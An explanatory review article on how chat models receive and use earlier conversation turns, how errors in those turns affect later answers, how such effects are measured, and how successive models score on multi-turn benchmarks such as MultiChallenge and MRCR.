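# How language models use earlier turns of a conversation, and how errors in those turns affect later answers

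## How a chat model receives earlier turns, and how their effect is measured

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all run on such models. People rarely put everything they want into one message. They correct replies and add conditions as they go, so the right answer to a later message often depends on earlier turns. The model therefore works from the conversation history, which contains all the earlier user messages and its own replies. This history can help by supplying facts that the latest message leaves out, but it can also do damage, because a mistake in an early reply stays in the text the model uses to produce later ones. The two effects are easy to confuse because a single change to the history can alter both. Research on the subject goes back to at least 2019.

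### What the model receives

By default, a chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the application sends the model all the earlier turns (a turn is a user message and the reply to it) followed by the new message, and the model computes its reply from that text. Anthropic's developer page *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless by default, so developers send the full history with each request. OpenAI likewise describes each request as "independent and stateless" and tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input.

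Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so the developer sends only the new message. The old turns are still part of the input. When a developer links a request to an earlier response, OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in the chain again.

Every message in the transcript has a role label, which is "user" for what the person wrote, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "system" for the developer's instructions. A developer can also write assistant messages by hand, as Anthropic does in its sample code, and the model receives them in the same form as genuine replies. This lets experimenters write a wrong reply themselves and test how it affects later answers.

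The transcript has to fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's limit for a single request covers the input, the reply and any reasoning the model writes before the reply; for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it is 128,000 tokens. Thinking models, which write out reasoning before they answer, may or may not receive that reasoning again on later turns, depending on the model and the developer's settings. Two experiments can therefore both send "the full history" but give their models different text.

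### Ways of building the context

In a stateful task, the right answer depends on changes reported in earlier turns. For example, a user says that 40 crates have arrived at an empty warehouse, and the model replies that the stock is 40. The user then says that 15 crates have left, and the model replies with a new figure. In the third message, the user asks how many crates the warehouse holds. The right answer is 25, but that message mentions neither change.

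Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested models on tasks of this kind and set out three possible contexts in symbols. Other experimenters add a fourth, the current message alone. If uₜ is the user's message at turn t and rₜ is the model's reply to it, the application can send:

- the full history, (u₁, r₁, …, uₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, uₜ), here both reports, both replies and the question;
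- the user-only history, (u₁, …, uₜ), here the two reports and the question;
- a state summary with the current message, (sₜ₋₁, uₜ), here a line giving the stock as 25, and the question;
- the current message alone, uₜ, which leaves the model nothing to calculate from.

In the warehouse example, the user's messages alone are enough to determine the answer, since 40 minus 15 is 25 whatever the model said earlier. But a user who writes "make the second paragraph shorter" is referring to text that appears only in the model's earlier reply. Removing the model's replies to test whether they do harm is therefore fair only when the user's messages contain everything the task requires.

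Experimenters remove the assistant's replies in different ways. Şenol deleted them, so the user messages directly followed one another. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, kept the alternating user and assistant turns but replaced each reply with the placeholder "Response provided". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did the same with the word "Acknowledged". They describe this neutral replacement as a diagnostic rather than a correction, because the placeholder contains no information about the task, right or wrong.

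All these methods also shorten the text, and deletion moves the remaining messages closer together. Şenol therefore describes a net effect of keeping the replies and does not attribute it to their content alone. Li and colleagues ran a control for length by repeating "Acknowledged" until the filler had as many words as the original reply.

A state summary changes even more at once. In Şenol's experiment, a separate program calculated the summary, so it was guaranteed to be correct. Using it also made the context much shorter and removed the earlier replies. A higher score with such a summary is good evidence that it works as a remedy, but doesn't show which of the three changes raised the score. A summary written by a model can also omit a fact, repeat an old error, or present the model's suggestion as the user's decision.

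### Benefit, net effect and planted errors

The history effect is the change in a model's score when an experimenter alters the history but not the current request. Its size and even its sign depend on which two histories the experimenter compares. The scores below are invented and describe one model attempting the same 100 tasks under five conditions.

| What the model receives along with the question | Right answers out of 100 |
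|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| The earlier user messages | 70 |
| The earlier user messages and the model's own replies | 60 |
| The earlier user messages and replies with every error corrected | 80 |
| The same corrected replies, with one planted error | 35 |

The benefit of having the history is 60 minus 20, or +40. The net effect of keeping the model's own replies is 60 minus 70, or −10. One planted error, meaning a wrong statement that the experimenter inserts, causes a drop of 80 minus 35, or 45. So the history helps this model a great deal but can also mislead it badly.

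The net effect of −10 combines a gain of 10 from correct replies with a loss of 20 from errors. With every reply corrected, the model gets 80 right, 10 more than with the user messages alone, presumably because it can use a correct running total instead of adding everything up again. With the replies it actually wrote, it gets 60 right, 20 fewer than with the corrected ones. That loss can be attributed to the errors only if the corrected replies differ from the originals in nothing else, which is hard to arrange because a corrected reply may also be shorter or clearer.

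The measured effect of an error also depends on the baseline. With the planted error, the model gets 35 right, 15 more than with no history. A researcher who ran only those two conditions would correctly conclude that history helps, but would miss the loss of 45 relative to an error-free history. Comparing the planted error with the model's ordinary full history would show a loss of 25, which understates the effect of an error because some of the ordinary histories already contain errors.

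*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of earlier mistakes. Models kept a running sum over many turns, and the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. When that share is zero, any drop in accuracy between the first turn and a late one comes from the length of the conversation. If accuracy at the same late turn drops further as the share rises, the mistakes caused the additional drop. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. Huang and colleagues use a broader term, context pollution, for errors, fabrications and stylistic habits that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones.

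In stateful tasks, researchers must also choose what to count as an error. Suppose the model's second reply gives the stock as 30 instead of 25, and the user then reports a delivery of 10 more crates. The model answers 40. The correct total is 35, but the model added the 10 crates correctly. Its answer would count as correct under Sinha and colleagues' "turn accuracy", which scores only the latest update, but as wrong on a benchmark that checks the total. A fall in turn accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes, while a fall in correct totals may only mean that it is carrying an old one forward.

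A planted error measures how vulnerable a model is, but the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the model makes such errors unprompted. If the invented model made one in every tenth conversation, a penalty of 45 points would lower its average by about 4.5. Averages also hide changes that cancel out. A net loss of 10 correct answers can mean that 10 turned from right to wrong, or that 25 turned wrong and 15 turned right. Li and colleagues found changes in both directions when they blanked out earlier replies.

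Most of these experiments replay a recorded conversation, changing the model's messages but keeping the user's as they were. A real user who read that 30 crates remained might have objected, and the next message would then have been different. Li and colleagues therefore describe their results as conditional on the recorded messages. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) make a more general point about studies in which people talk with chatbots. Because both sides produce the history together, the effect of one message and the effect of the whole conversation are separate quantities, and each needs its own assumptions. A replay comes closer to measuring the effect of particular messages, but it cannot show how a live exchange would have gone.

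### Sensitivity and good use

Some experiments record only whether a model's output changes when the conversation history does. Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, reasoned that a model makes little use of a kind of information if destroying that information hardly affects it. They measured the effect by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next reply. Their inference is reasonable, but a large effect doesn't show that a model uses its history well, because the output can change for the worse. For example, an experimenter might plant a false stock figure of 30 in the warehouse conversation, where the correct answer is 25. A model that changes its answer from 25 to 30 is highly sensitive to its history but uses it badly, and a model that still answers 25 is better even though its output doesn't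 change.

The same gap exists in more refined measures. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, compared a model's predictions after a conversation, h, with its predictions after a single prompt, c, containing the same information from the user. For a task q and an answer that begins with the words s, they defined

Ψ(q, s) = D_KL( π(· | h, s) ‖ π(· | c, s) ),

where π gives the probability of each possible next token and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. A large value shows that the form of the conversation altered the prediction at that point in the answer. As Lin and colleagues note, it does not identify which part of the history was responsible. A value near zero is no proof of correctness either, because the model may make the same mistake in both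 settings.

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured separately whether earlier turns changed an answer and whether they improved it, using 180 real conversations. GPT-5.4 mini answered each final message with the full conversation, with the final message alone, and with a summary of the earlier turns of at most 160 words. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the answers differed materially, meaning in a way that could change what the user does, and rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it met the request. Without the history, 44.7% of answers differed materially from those with it, but this figure doesn't measure whether the history made them better. In the ratings, answers based on the full conversation scored higher in 36.2% of cases, lower in 6.0%, and the same in the rest.

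The summaries brought the average rating to 3.78, against 3.80 for the full conversation, yet 30.8% of the answers still differed materially. Many requests have more than one good answer, and the summary may have led the model to choose a different one. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because Tannenbaum generated only one answer per condition and a model can make different recommendations in response to the same prompt. Measuring how much of the difference comes from the summary would require repeated answers to an identical context.

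### Absolute and relative drops

Comparisons between models also depend on how the drop in score is calculated. Suppose replacing a good history with a bad one lowers one model's score from 0.90 to 0.60 and another's from 0.60 to 0.40. The first model's score falls more in absolute terms, by 0.30 against 0.20, but both fall by a third in relative terms. If errors are counted instead, the first model's error rate quadruples, from 10% to 40%, while the second's rises by half, from 40% to 60%.

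Which of two models copes better with a conversation can depend on whether the drop in score is measured in points or as a share of the original score. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either whole or in pieces over several turns. On mathematics, splitting the tasks lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 88.1 to 58.7 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 73.9 to 47.1. GPT-4o-mini lost more points (29.4 against 26.8), but Claude 3 Haiku lost a larger share of its score (36% against 33%).

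For that experiment, Laban and colleagues report both a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 points or about 28% of the starting score, and an average drop of 39%. The percentages differ because, to get the 39%, they expressed each model's multi-turn score on each task as a percentage of its single-turn score and then averaged the results. Small falls from low scores have a large effect on such an average. On a summarisation task, for example, Claude 3 Haiku fell from 11.6 to 1.6, a drop of 10 points, or 86%. Absolute gaps have the opposite weakness, because a score that starts near the bottom cannot fall much further. Li and colleagues report absolute gaps and warn that these may depend partly on where each model started.

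## Scrambled conversation histories in the dialogue systems of 2019

Early neural chatbots often gave dull replies such as "Thank you" or wandered off the subject. Many researchers suspected that the models made poor use of earlier turns, but few had tested this. In 2019, Sankar and colleagues tested it by damaging the conversation history in various ways and measuring how much the models' predictions changed. They assumed that if the predictions barely changed, the model had made little use of the information the damage removed.

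### The models and the ten perturbations

The experimenters trained three kinds of model to predict the next utterance (one speaker's turn) from the earlier ones. The simplest was a recurrent network, which reads the history word by word and keeps a compressed record of what it has read. The second was a recurrent network with attention, which gives the model access to individual earlier words as it produces a reply. The third was a transformer, the attention-based design behind today's chat models. All three were tiny. The transformer had only two layers, because a version of the size then usual in machine translation overfitted, meaning it matched the training conversations closely but predicted new ones badly.

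The conversations came from four collections:

- DailyDialog, with 13,000 everyday conversations;
- Persona Chat, with 10,900 chats between people playing assigned characters;
- MutualFriends, with 11,000 conversations in which two speakers work out which friend they have in common;
- bAbI dialog, with 1,000 artificial restaurant bookings.

The experimenters trained the models on intact conversations and applied the ten perturbations, one at a time, only at test time. Five of these rearranged or removed whole utterances: shuffling them, reversing their order, dropping the first, dropping the last, or keeping only the last. The other five rearranged or removed words within every utterance: shuffling them, reversing their order, deleting 30% of them at random, deleting all nouns, or deleting all verbs.

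Sankar and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity. For a reply of m words, y₁ to yₘ, that follows a history x, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/m) Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x) ).

A perplexity of 29 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely words. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. The reply in the formula is the one recorded in the dataset, and it stays the same when the history changes, so a rise in perplexity means that the altered history made that reply less likely. Measuring perplexity requires no human judges, and it can detect a shift in the model's probabilities even when the model would still produce the same reply.

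### Results by task and architecture

The table shows the perplexity with an intact history, then the increase under four of the perturbations. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Dataset and model | Intact history | Utterances shuffled | Only last utterance kept | Nouns deleted | Words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog, recurrent | 32.90 | +3.35 | +1.70 | +1.06 | +3.37 |
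| DailyDialog, recurrent with attention | 29.65 | +2.54 | +4.76 | +2.22 | +2.82 |
| DailyDialog, transformer | 28.73 | +0.82 | +3.28 | +2.60 | +0.15 |
| Persona Chat, recurrent | 43.24 | +6.29 | +3.27 | +0.75 | +1.29 |
| Persona Chat, recurrent with attention | 42.90 | +6.70 | +4.44 | +1.20 | +2.03 |
| Persona Chat, transformer | 40.78 | +1.22 | +1.90 | +0.32 | +0.01 |
| MutualFriends, recurrent | 14.17 | +1.42 | +1.44 | +0.61 | +0.31 |
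| MutualFriends, recurrent with attention | 10.60 | +1.24 | +32.13 | +3.28 | +2.35 |
| MutualFriends, transformer | 10.63 | +1.06 | +20.11 | +1.50 | +0.07 |
| Restaurant booking, recurrent | 1.28 | +43.61 | +1.31 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Restaurant booking, recurrent with attention | 1.06 | +41.21 | +9.14 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Restaurant booking, transformer | 1.07 | +0.38 | +4.06 | +0.37 | +0.00 |

Shuffling the words in every utterance raised the transformer's perplexity by only 0.15 on DailyDialog and 0.01 on Persona Chat. Sankar and colleagues suggested that the transformer might be treating the history much like a bag of words, an unordered collection. They concluded that the models left much of the available information unused.

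On MutualFriends, however, keeping only the last utterance raised perplexity substantially, by about 20 for the transformer and 32 for the recurrent network with attention. The speakers in that task compare their friends' attributes one by one, so the last utterance alone contains little information about what they have already ruled out. Perplexity rose by only 1.44 for the plain recurrent network, but that network also performed worst of the three with the full history, which suggests that it never learned to use the earlier utterances.

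The difference between architectures was largest on the restaurant task. Shuffling the utterances raised perplexity by about 41 to 44 for the two recurrent models and by 0.38 for the transformer. Sankar and colleagues inferred that recurrent models might capture the course of a conversation better. But with intact histories, the transformer predicted replies almost as well as the better recurrent model (a perplexity of 1.07 against 1.06), so any failure to learn the order of utterances made little difference to its predictions on this task.

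### How far the inference holds

A model's perplexity can rise sharply even when it still has all the information it needs. In the restaurant task, the plain recurrent network's perplexity rose by 43.61 when the utterances were shuffled, but by only 1.31 when all but the last one were deleted, although the shuffled history still contained every word. This is probably because the network was trained only on histories in their proper order, with the utterance to answer at the end, so shuffling led it to predict the wrong next step in the booking. Sankar and colleagues marked the most sensitive model as the best in each comparison, but sensitivity to order is a weakness if the user gives the same details in a different order.

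The rises also compare differently in absolute and relative terms. The transformer's rise of 0.38 on the restaurant task is small next to 41, but it is a 36% increase on a starting perplexity of 1.07. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct words, which is one divided by the perplexity, fell from about 93% to 69%. Shuffling the utterances in DailyDialog raised the same model's perplexity by 0.82, a larger rise in points but only 3% of its starting value.

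A small rise in perplexity can hide large changes in the probabilities of a few important words. Suppose shuffling cut the probability of one word in every 400 to a tenth of its former value and left the others unchanged. The transformer's perplexity on DailyDialog would rise from 28.73 to about 28.90, close to the change Sankar and colleagues measured. If those words were the prices and times the customer had asked about, the damage to the replies would be serious.

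Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, argue that perplexity is unreliable for long texts because this averaging obscures the tokens that depend on distant context. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), proves a related limitation. In a broad class of transformers, any model that can copy a sequence correctly and with complete confidence at any length will copy some other long sequences wrongly, even though its perplexity on them approaches the perfect value of 1. Their test used a sequence of all zeros and another that was identical except that its last digit was 1. An error on that digit barely affects an average over the whole string.

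The reference text is another difficulty, because a conversation usually allows many good replies but the dataset contains only one. If that reply is "Let me check", its probability may be the same whether or not the model has the customer's request right, while the probabilities of more specific replies change a lot.

Even if a model ignores word order, it may still use the words. Removing the nouns from DailyDialog histories raised the transformer's perplexity by 2.60, the largest rise of the three models and about 17 times the effect of shuffling the words. In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, a customer in a shop asks for Chinese-style clothing and wants to buy a silk coat, and the assistant points out some handmade ones. The recurrent network with attention continues with "How much is it?" whether or not the words are scrambled. The reply makes sense both times because the scrambled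 history still contains "buy", "silk" and "coat".

Whether the order of utterances matters also depends on the conversation. In the warehouse example, the final stock is the same whichever change the user reports first. But if a user sets a budget of $900 and later raises it to $1,200, the correct budget depends on which figure came last. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in training. Shuffling the turns of the training dialogues mainly reduced consistency on the fifth of dialogues whose later turns depended most on earlier ones.

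Such dependence is common in real use. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, searched the user messages of 8,133 chatbot conversations for explicit cues such as a budget, a correction or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the conversations from a commercial collection and 44.8% of those from a public one, an earlier message contained a kind of cue that the last message lacked. A small average effect on a collection of casual chats is therefore weak evidence about requests that depend on earlier messages.

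### Repeating the test on larger models

Within months, He, Liu and Cho (2019), in *Analyzing the Forgetting Problem in Pretrain-Finetuning of Open-domain Dialogue Response Models*, repeated two of the perturbations on a larger transformer, with six layers in each of its two halves. They trained one version only on dialogue. They first trained another to predict the next sentence in 100 million sentences of news (pretraining), then trained it further on dialogue (fine-tuning).

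On DailyDialog, shuffling the words raised the perplexity of the dialogue-only version by 12% and that of the pretrained version by 41%. Deleting 30% of the words raised it by 28% and 64%. The pretrained version was much better at predicting replies from intact histories, with a perplexity of 11.54 against 24.83. The increases differ less in points (about 3.0 against 4.7 for shuffling, and 7.0 against 7.4 for deletion), but percentages are the fairer comparison because a given percentage rise in perplexity always means the same proportional fall in the typical probability per word.

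The near-total insensitivity to word order in 2019 was therefore not a fixed property of transformers. In Sankar and colleagues' two-layer model, the same perturbation had raised perplexity by about 0.5%. Size and pretraining both probably contributed to the difference, although the two teams also prepared their data differently. The pretrained model was more sensitive before it was fine-tuned on dialogue, when shuffling the words raised its perplexity by 110%. He and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had made the model lose part of its ability to use context. Mixing news text back into the fine-tuning data restored some of the sensitivity and slightly improved the model's predictions.

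Other researchers treated sensitivity as a sign of quality. *Which Kind Is Better in Open-domain Multi-turn Dialog, Hierarchical or Non-hierarchical Models?* (2020) used the perturbations to rank architectures, and *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) used them in a training method meant to make models attend more to the history. Both uses call for caution, because in the restaurant results the models most affected by shuffled utterances had no real advantage in predicting ordinary replies.

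No published study appears to have measured how all ten perturbations affect the perplexity of a current chat model. Researchers now more often remove the model's earlier replies, as Huang and colleagues did, and those who still change the order usually count changed or incorrect answers.

A revised version of *MORTAR*, by Guo, Aleti and colleagues (2024), uses a test similar to the original one. Eight models, from the very small Qwen2-0.5B to OpenAI's GPT-5, answered series of questions about a story. The experimenters shuffled, removed or repeated the questions, then checked automatically whether each question still meant the same thing. After a shuffle, for example, "How old is he?" may refer to Bob instead of Alex. Giving the same answer as before counts as an error only if the question's meaning has changed; otherwise the answer should stay the same.

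GPT-5 got 5.79% of the questions wrong in their original order and failed 20.65% of the checks after the perturbations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the checks compare pairs of answers, and only 75.8% of the reported failures were genuine in a manual sample covering all the models. About 43% of GPT-5's failures came from giving the original answer when the altered history required a different one, compared with 8% for the smallest model. Part of this difference comes from the test itself, since a weak model seldom gives the original answer at all. The automatic check was also wrong about roughly a fifth of the questions whose meaning it judged to have changed. Still, the result is a reason not to treat stable answers as a sign that a model uses the history well.

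*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026; not the similarly titled paper by Lin and colleagues) tested turn order more recently, using artificial dialogues built from question-answering datasets. Reordering the turns changed the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on 8.5% to 18.5% of items. Some of these changes may be due to chance. In other parts of the audit, Paruchuri and colleagues sent the same models identical inputs repeatedly, and 3% to 15% of answers changed on two medical datasets, but this control did not cover the artificial dialogues. They left the turn-order result out of their main findings because their scoring methods for dialogues were too uneven.

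Large models may also be insensitive to scrambling, but for a different reason from the small transformer of 2019. They may be able to put the text back in order. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could largely restore sentences even when the letters of every word were scrambled. The same explanation may apply to *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (2024), in which shuffling the words of the facts supplied with a question hardly affected the accuracy of large language models. If scrambling barely changes a model's output, the model may therefore either have never used the order or have recovered it.

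*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), includes a control that separates the effect of word order from that of content. The experimenters altered models' written reasoning, rather than dialogue, and made each model answer immediately from the altered text. On competition mathematics, shuffling all the words barely changed OLMo-3.1-32B's score, from 78.00% to 77.67%, but replacing them with random words reduced it to zero. The reasoning often already contained the final answer, so the model mostly had to find the answer rather than work it out. On programming problems, where the answer is itself a sequence of instructions, shuffling the words cut the same model's score from 55.91% to 0.25%.

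## Scores of successive models on tasks that depend on earlier turns

Scrambling a conversation shows whether a model's output depends on the earlier turns, but not whether the model draws the right conclusion from them. Researchers test that by writing conversations that end with a request whose correct answer depends on what came before. Models released in 2026 score far higher on such tests than models from 2024. They also improved at mathematics, programming and much else, so higher scores alone don't show that they have become better at using earlier turns.

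### MultiChallenge

The best-known test of this kind comes from Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, collected 273 conversations of up to ten turns, with an average length of about 1,200 words. They fall into four categories:

- Instruction retention (69 conversations): the user sets a rule in the first message, such as never to suggest films with an age rating of 15 or 18, and the last reply must still follow it.
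- Inference memory (113): the last request depends on a detail that the user mentioned earlier and doesn't repeat.
- Reliable versioned editing (41): the user and the model revise a text or plan several times, and the user then refers back to one of the earlier versions.
- Self-coherence (50): the user's last message conflicts with something the model said earlier, and the model should point this out instead of simply agreeing.

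In one inference-memory item, the user wants an Italian restaurant in Chicago for dinner with a girlfriend and mentions in passing that she has nut allergies. Later the user asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, without mentioning the allergies again. A response fails if it includes a recipe with nuts.

Another language model grades the replies. For each conversation, a human annotator writes a yes-or-no question that the grader can answer from the final reply alone, in this case whether any of the recipes contains nuts. Grading therefore doesn't require understanding the conversation, which is the ability the test is meant to measure. The model's grades matched those of human raters about 94% of the time. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave it the whole conversation and general criteria instead, agreement was 37%.

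At the benchmark's launch in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 41.4%, followed by OpenAI's o1-preview at 37.2%, while GPT-4o scored 12.5%. These scores are low partly because the team kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models had failed, then reported the scores of the same six. In the automatic grading, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model that was not among the six, scored 16.9%, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. Later models were not used to select the conversations either, so some of the rise in scores since the launch would have appeared even without any progress.

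*MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that Scale has also changed the test, adopting Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader and revising about 54 tasks, a fifth of the total, to remove ambiguities. Agreement with human raters rose by more than five points. The scores below are from Scale Labs' current *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, in order of release for each company.

| Developer | Scores (%) |
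|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 36.35; Gemini 2.5 Pro 53.62; Gemini 3 Pro 65.67; Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.37 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 39.43; GPT-5 Thinking 63.19; GPT-5.1 Thinking 63.41; GPT-5.4 Pro 69.23 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking 51.58; Claude Opus 4 Thinking 58.62; Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking 58.97 |

The highest score on the leaderboard is 75.52%, by Meta's Muse Spark. In March 2026, when the top three models all scored between 63% and 66%, Gupta and Siegel wondered whether 66% was a soft ceiling for current methods. Newer models have passed it, but gains vary by company. Anthropic's scores rose by only about seven points. Google's nearly doubled from Gemini 2.0 Flash to the later Pro versions, though Flash belonged to a smaller and cheaper class of model.

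The early and late figures are not strictly comparable, because changing the grader can change scores considerably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4o, the original grader, often misjudged replies, and gives a second set of scores graded by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. With the new grader, GPT-4o's own score rose from 27.8% to 39.9% and GPT-4.1's from 38.3% to 46.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 10.5 points to 6.3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* gives GPT-5 a score of 69.6% with the o3-mini grader, about six points higher than Scale's figure.

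GPT-4.1 allows a rough comparison of the old scoring and the new. It scored 38.3% with the original grader and is listed at 39.43% on the current leaderboard. If Scale regraded it under the new rules, the revision barely changed its score, and most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and the models of 2026 comes from the models rather than the scoring. But one model is weak evidence, because a change of grader can affect models differently. OpenAI's change raised some scores by about 5 points and others by 16.

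On the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.02% without extended reasoning but only 37.15% with reasoning at its maximum setting, more than 20 points below its predecessor. Scale Labs gives no reason for the low score. A problem with the settings or the format of the replies seems at least as likely as a sudden loss of the ability to use earlier turns.

### Why editing an earlier version remains the hardest category

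At launch, versioned editing was only slightly harder than inference memory. The six models averaged 18.7% on editing and 20.9% on inference memory. By March 2026, the best score on inference memory had risen from 41.5% to 82.0%, while the best score on editing had risen from 39.0% to 57.5%. The 57.5% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way because the original editing category had only 41 conversations, but the average editing score across all the models was also low, at about 38.5%.

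One possible reason is that each item requires several correct steps. In one item, the user has changed a workshop schedule several times and asks for the version from before the ending time changed, with a new edit. The model has to identify that version, reproduce it without mixing in later changes, and make the edit. A mistake at any step can fail the item. If a model got each of the three steps right 83% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 57% of the items.

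The history also contains several nearly identical texts, only one of which is the right one to use. In the nut-allergy conversation, the relevant fact appears once and nothing contradicts it. Gupta and Siegel think editing a model's own earlier responses is difficult in a different way from recalling information or following instructions. They did not test which of the steps goes wrong.

### Finding one reply among many similar ones

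Multi-round coreference resolution, or MRCR, tests whether a model can find and reproduce the right one of several similar replies from earlier in a conversation. Google researchers introduced the task in 2024, and OpenAI released a public version in April 2025. In a long artificial conversation, a user requests many short pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are identical, for example for a poem about tapirs, and others are similar, such as a story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. At the end, the model must reproduce one of the replies, such as the second poem about tapirs.

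Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, describe the scoring. The model must begin its answer with a given string of random characters, and an answer without it scores zero. Otherwise a standard Python function compares the answer with the original text and calculates

ratio = 2M / T,

where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. An exact copy scores 1. A copy of the wrong poem still earns something for the characters it happens to share with the right one, so an average of 30% doesn't mean that the model found the right poem 30% of the time.

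In OpenAI's first published results, GPT-4o scored 31.9% and GPT-4.1 scored 57.2% on conversations of 128,000 tokens with two identical requests. Later results are for the harder version with eight identical requests, after a correction to about 5% of the tasks. The table combines figures from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*, which cover December 2025 to September 2026. A dash means these pages give no figure.

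| Length in tokens | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 65.3 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 98.1 | – | – |
| 8K–16K | 47.8 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 93.0 | – | – |
| 16K–32K | 44.0 | 95.3 | 97.2 | 96.5 | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 37.8 | 92.0 | 90.5 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 36.0 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 83.1 | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 29.6 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 87.5 | – | – |
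| 256K–512K | – | – | 57.5 | 81.5 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| 512K–1M | – | – | 36.6 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 96.3 |

Most of the improvement below 128,000 tokens came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.2 at these lengths, though GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than both in the 64K–128K band. Later gains came in very long conversations, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 in the longest band. OpenAI also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 128K–256K and 32.2% at 512K–1M.

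GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on the test at the lengths OpenAI reports, which is strong evidence that a current model can find and copy a specified earlier reply in a history of several hundred thousand tokens. The task is narrow, though. The user gives the number of the wanted reply, whereas in MultiChallenge the model has to infer which version the user means. Nothing in the history changes or turns out to be wrong, and the model doesn't have to calculate anything from the reply it finds.

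OpenAI says that Astra is also better at taking in new requirements while still following the original request, and that earlier models sometimes treated messages with new requirements as a new goal. This ability is closer to what MultiChallenge measures, but OpenAI's launch page gives no MultiChallenge score for Astra. The newest OpenAI model on Scale's leaderboard is GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026.

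### Agents and chains of tasks

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench test agents, which are models that use tools to complete a task over many steps. The agent handles customer-support cases in conversation with a customer played by another language model. On τ-bench's retail cases, GPT-4o scored 60.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 68.0%. On τ²-bench's telecom cases, OpenAI reports on successive pages 96.7% for GPT-5, 95.6% for GPT-5.1, 98.7% for GPT-5.2, 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 98.0% for GPT-5.5.

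The apparent dip at GPT-5.4 probably reflects a change in prompts more than a difference between models. OpenAI added a short helpful instruction to the prompt when it tested GPT-5.2 but used the original prompts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The choice of model to play the customer also affects scores. When OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the customer instead of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1's score as the retail agent rose from 68.0% to 73.6%. Most telecom scores are above 95%, so the test can no longer show much difference between new models. It also measures the use of history only indirectly, because an agent that has lost track of a customer's details can often look them up again.

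In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, presented at the PACIS 2026 conference, Schweim and Ahmad made each step depend more directly on the model's earlier work. Ten models extended and reorganised a Python program step by step. Automatic tests checked the program after each step, and a model that failed had one chance to correct its code. GPT-5 completed the longest chains of steps and had the highest recovery rate. Across the ten models, however, chain length and recovery were only partly correlated, and some smaller models recovered well despite chains of moderate length.

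Two models can complete a similar number of steps in a chain even if one rarely makes mistakes and the other makes more but fixes most of them. Suppose a chain ends when both a step and its retry fail. A model that gets 95% of steps right at the first attempt and repairs 20% of its failures will complete 24 steps on average. One that gets 85% right and repairs 70% of its failures will complete about 21. Recovery here also depends on the model receiving a test result that shows it has failed. In an ordinary conversation, an early mistake may remain because no one points it out.

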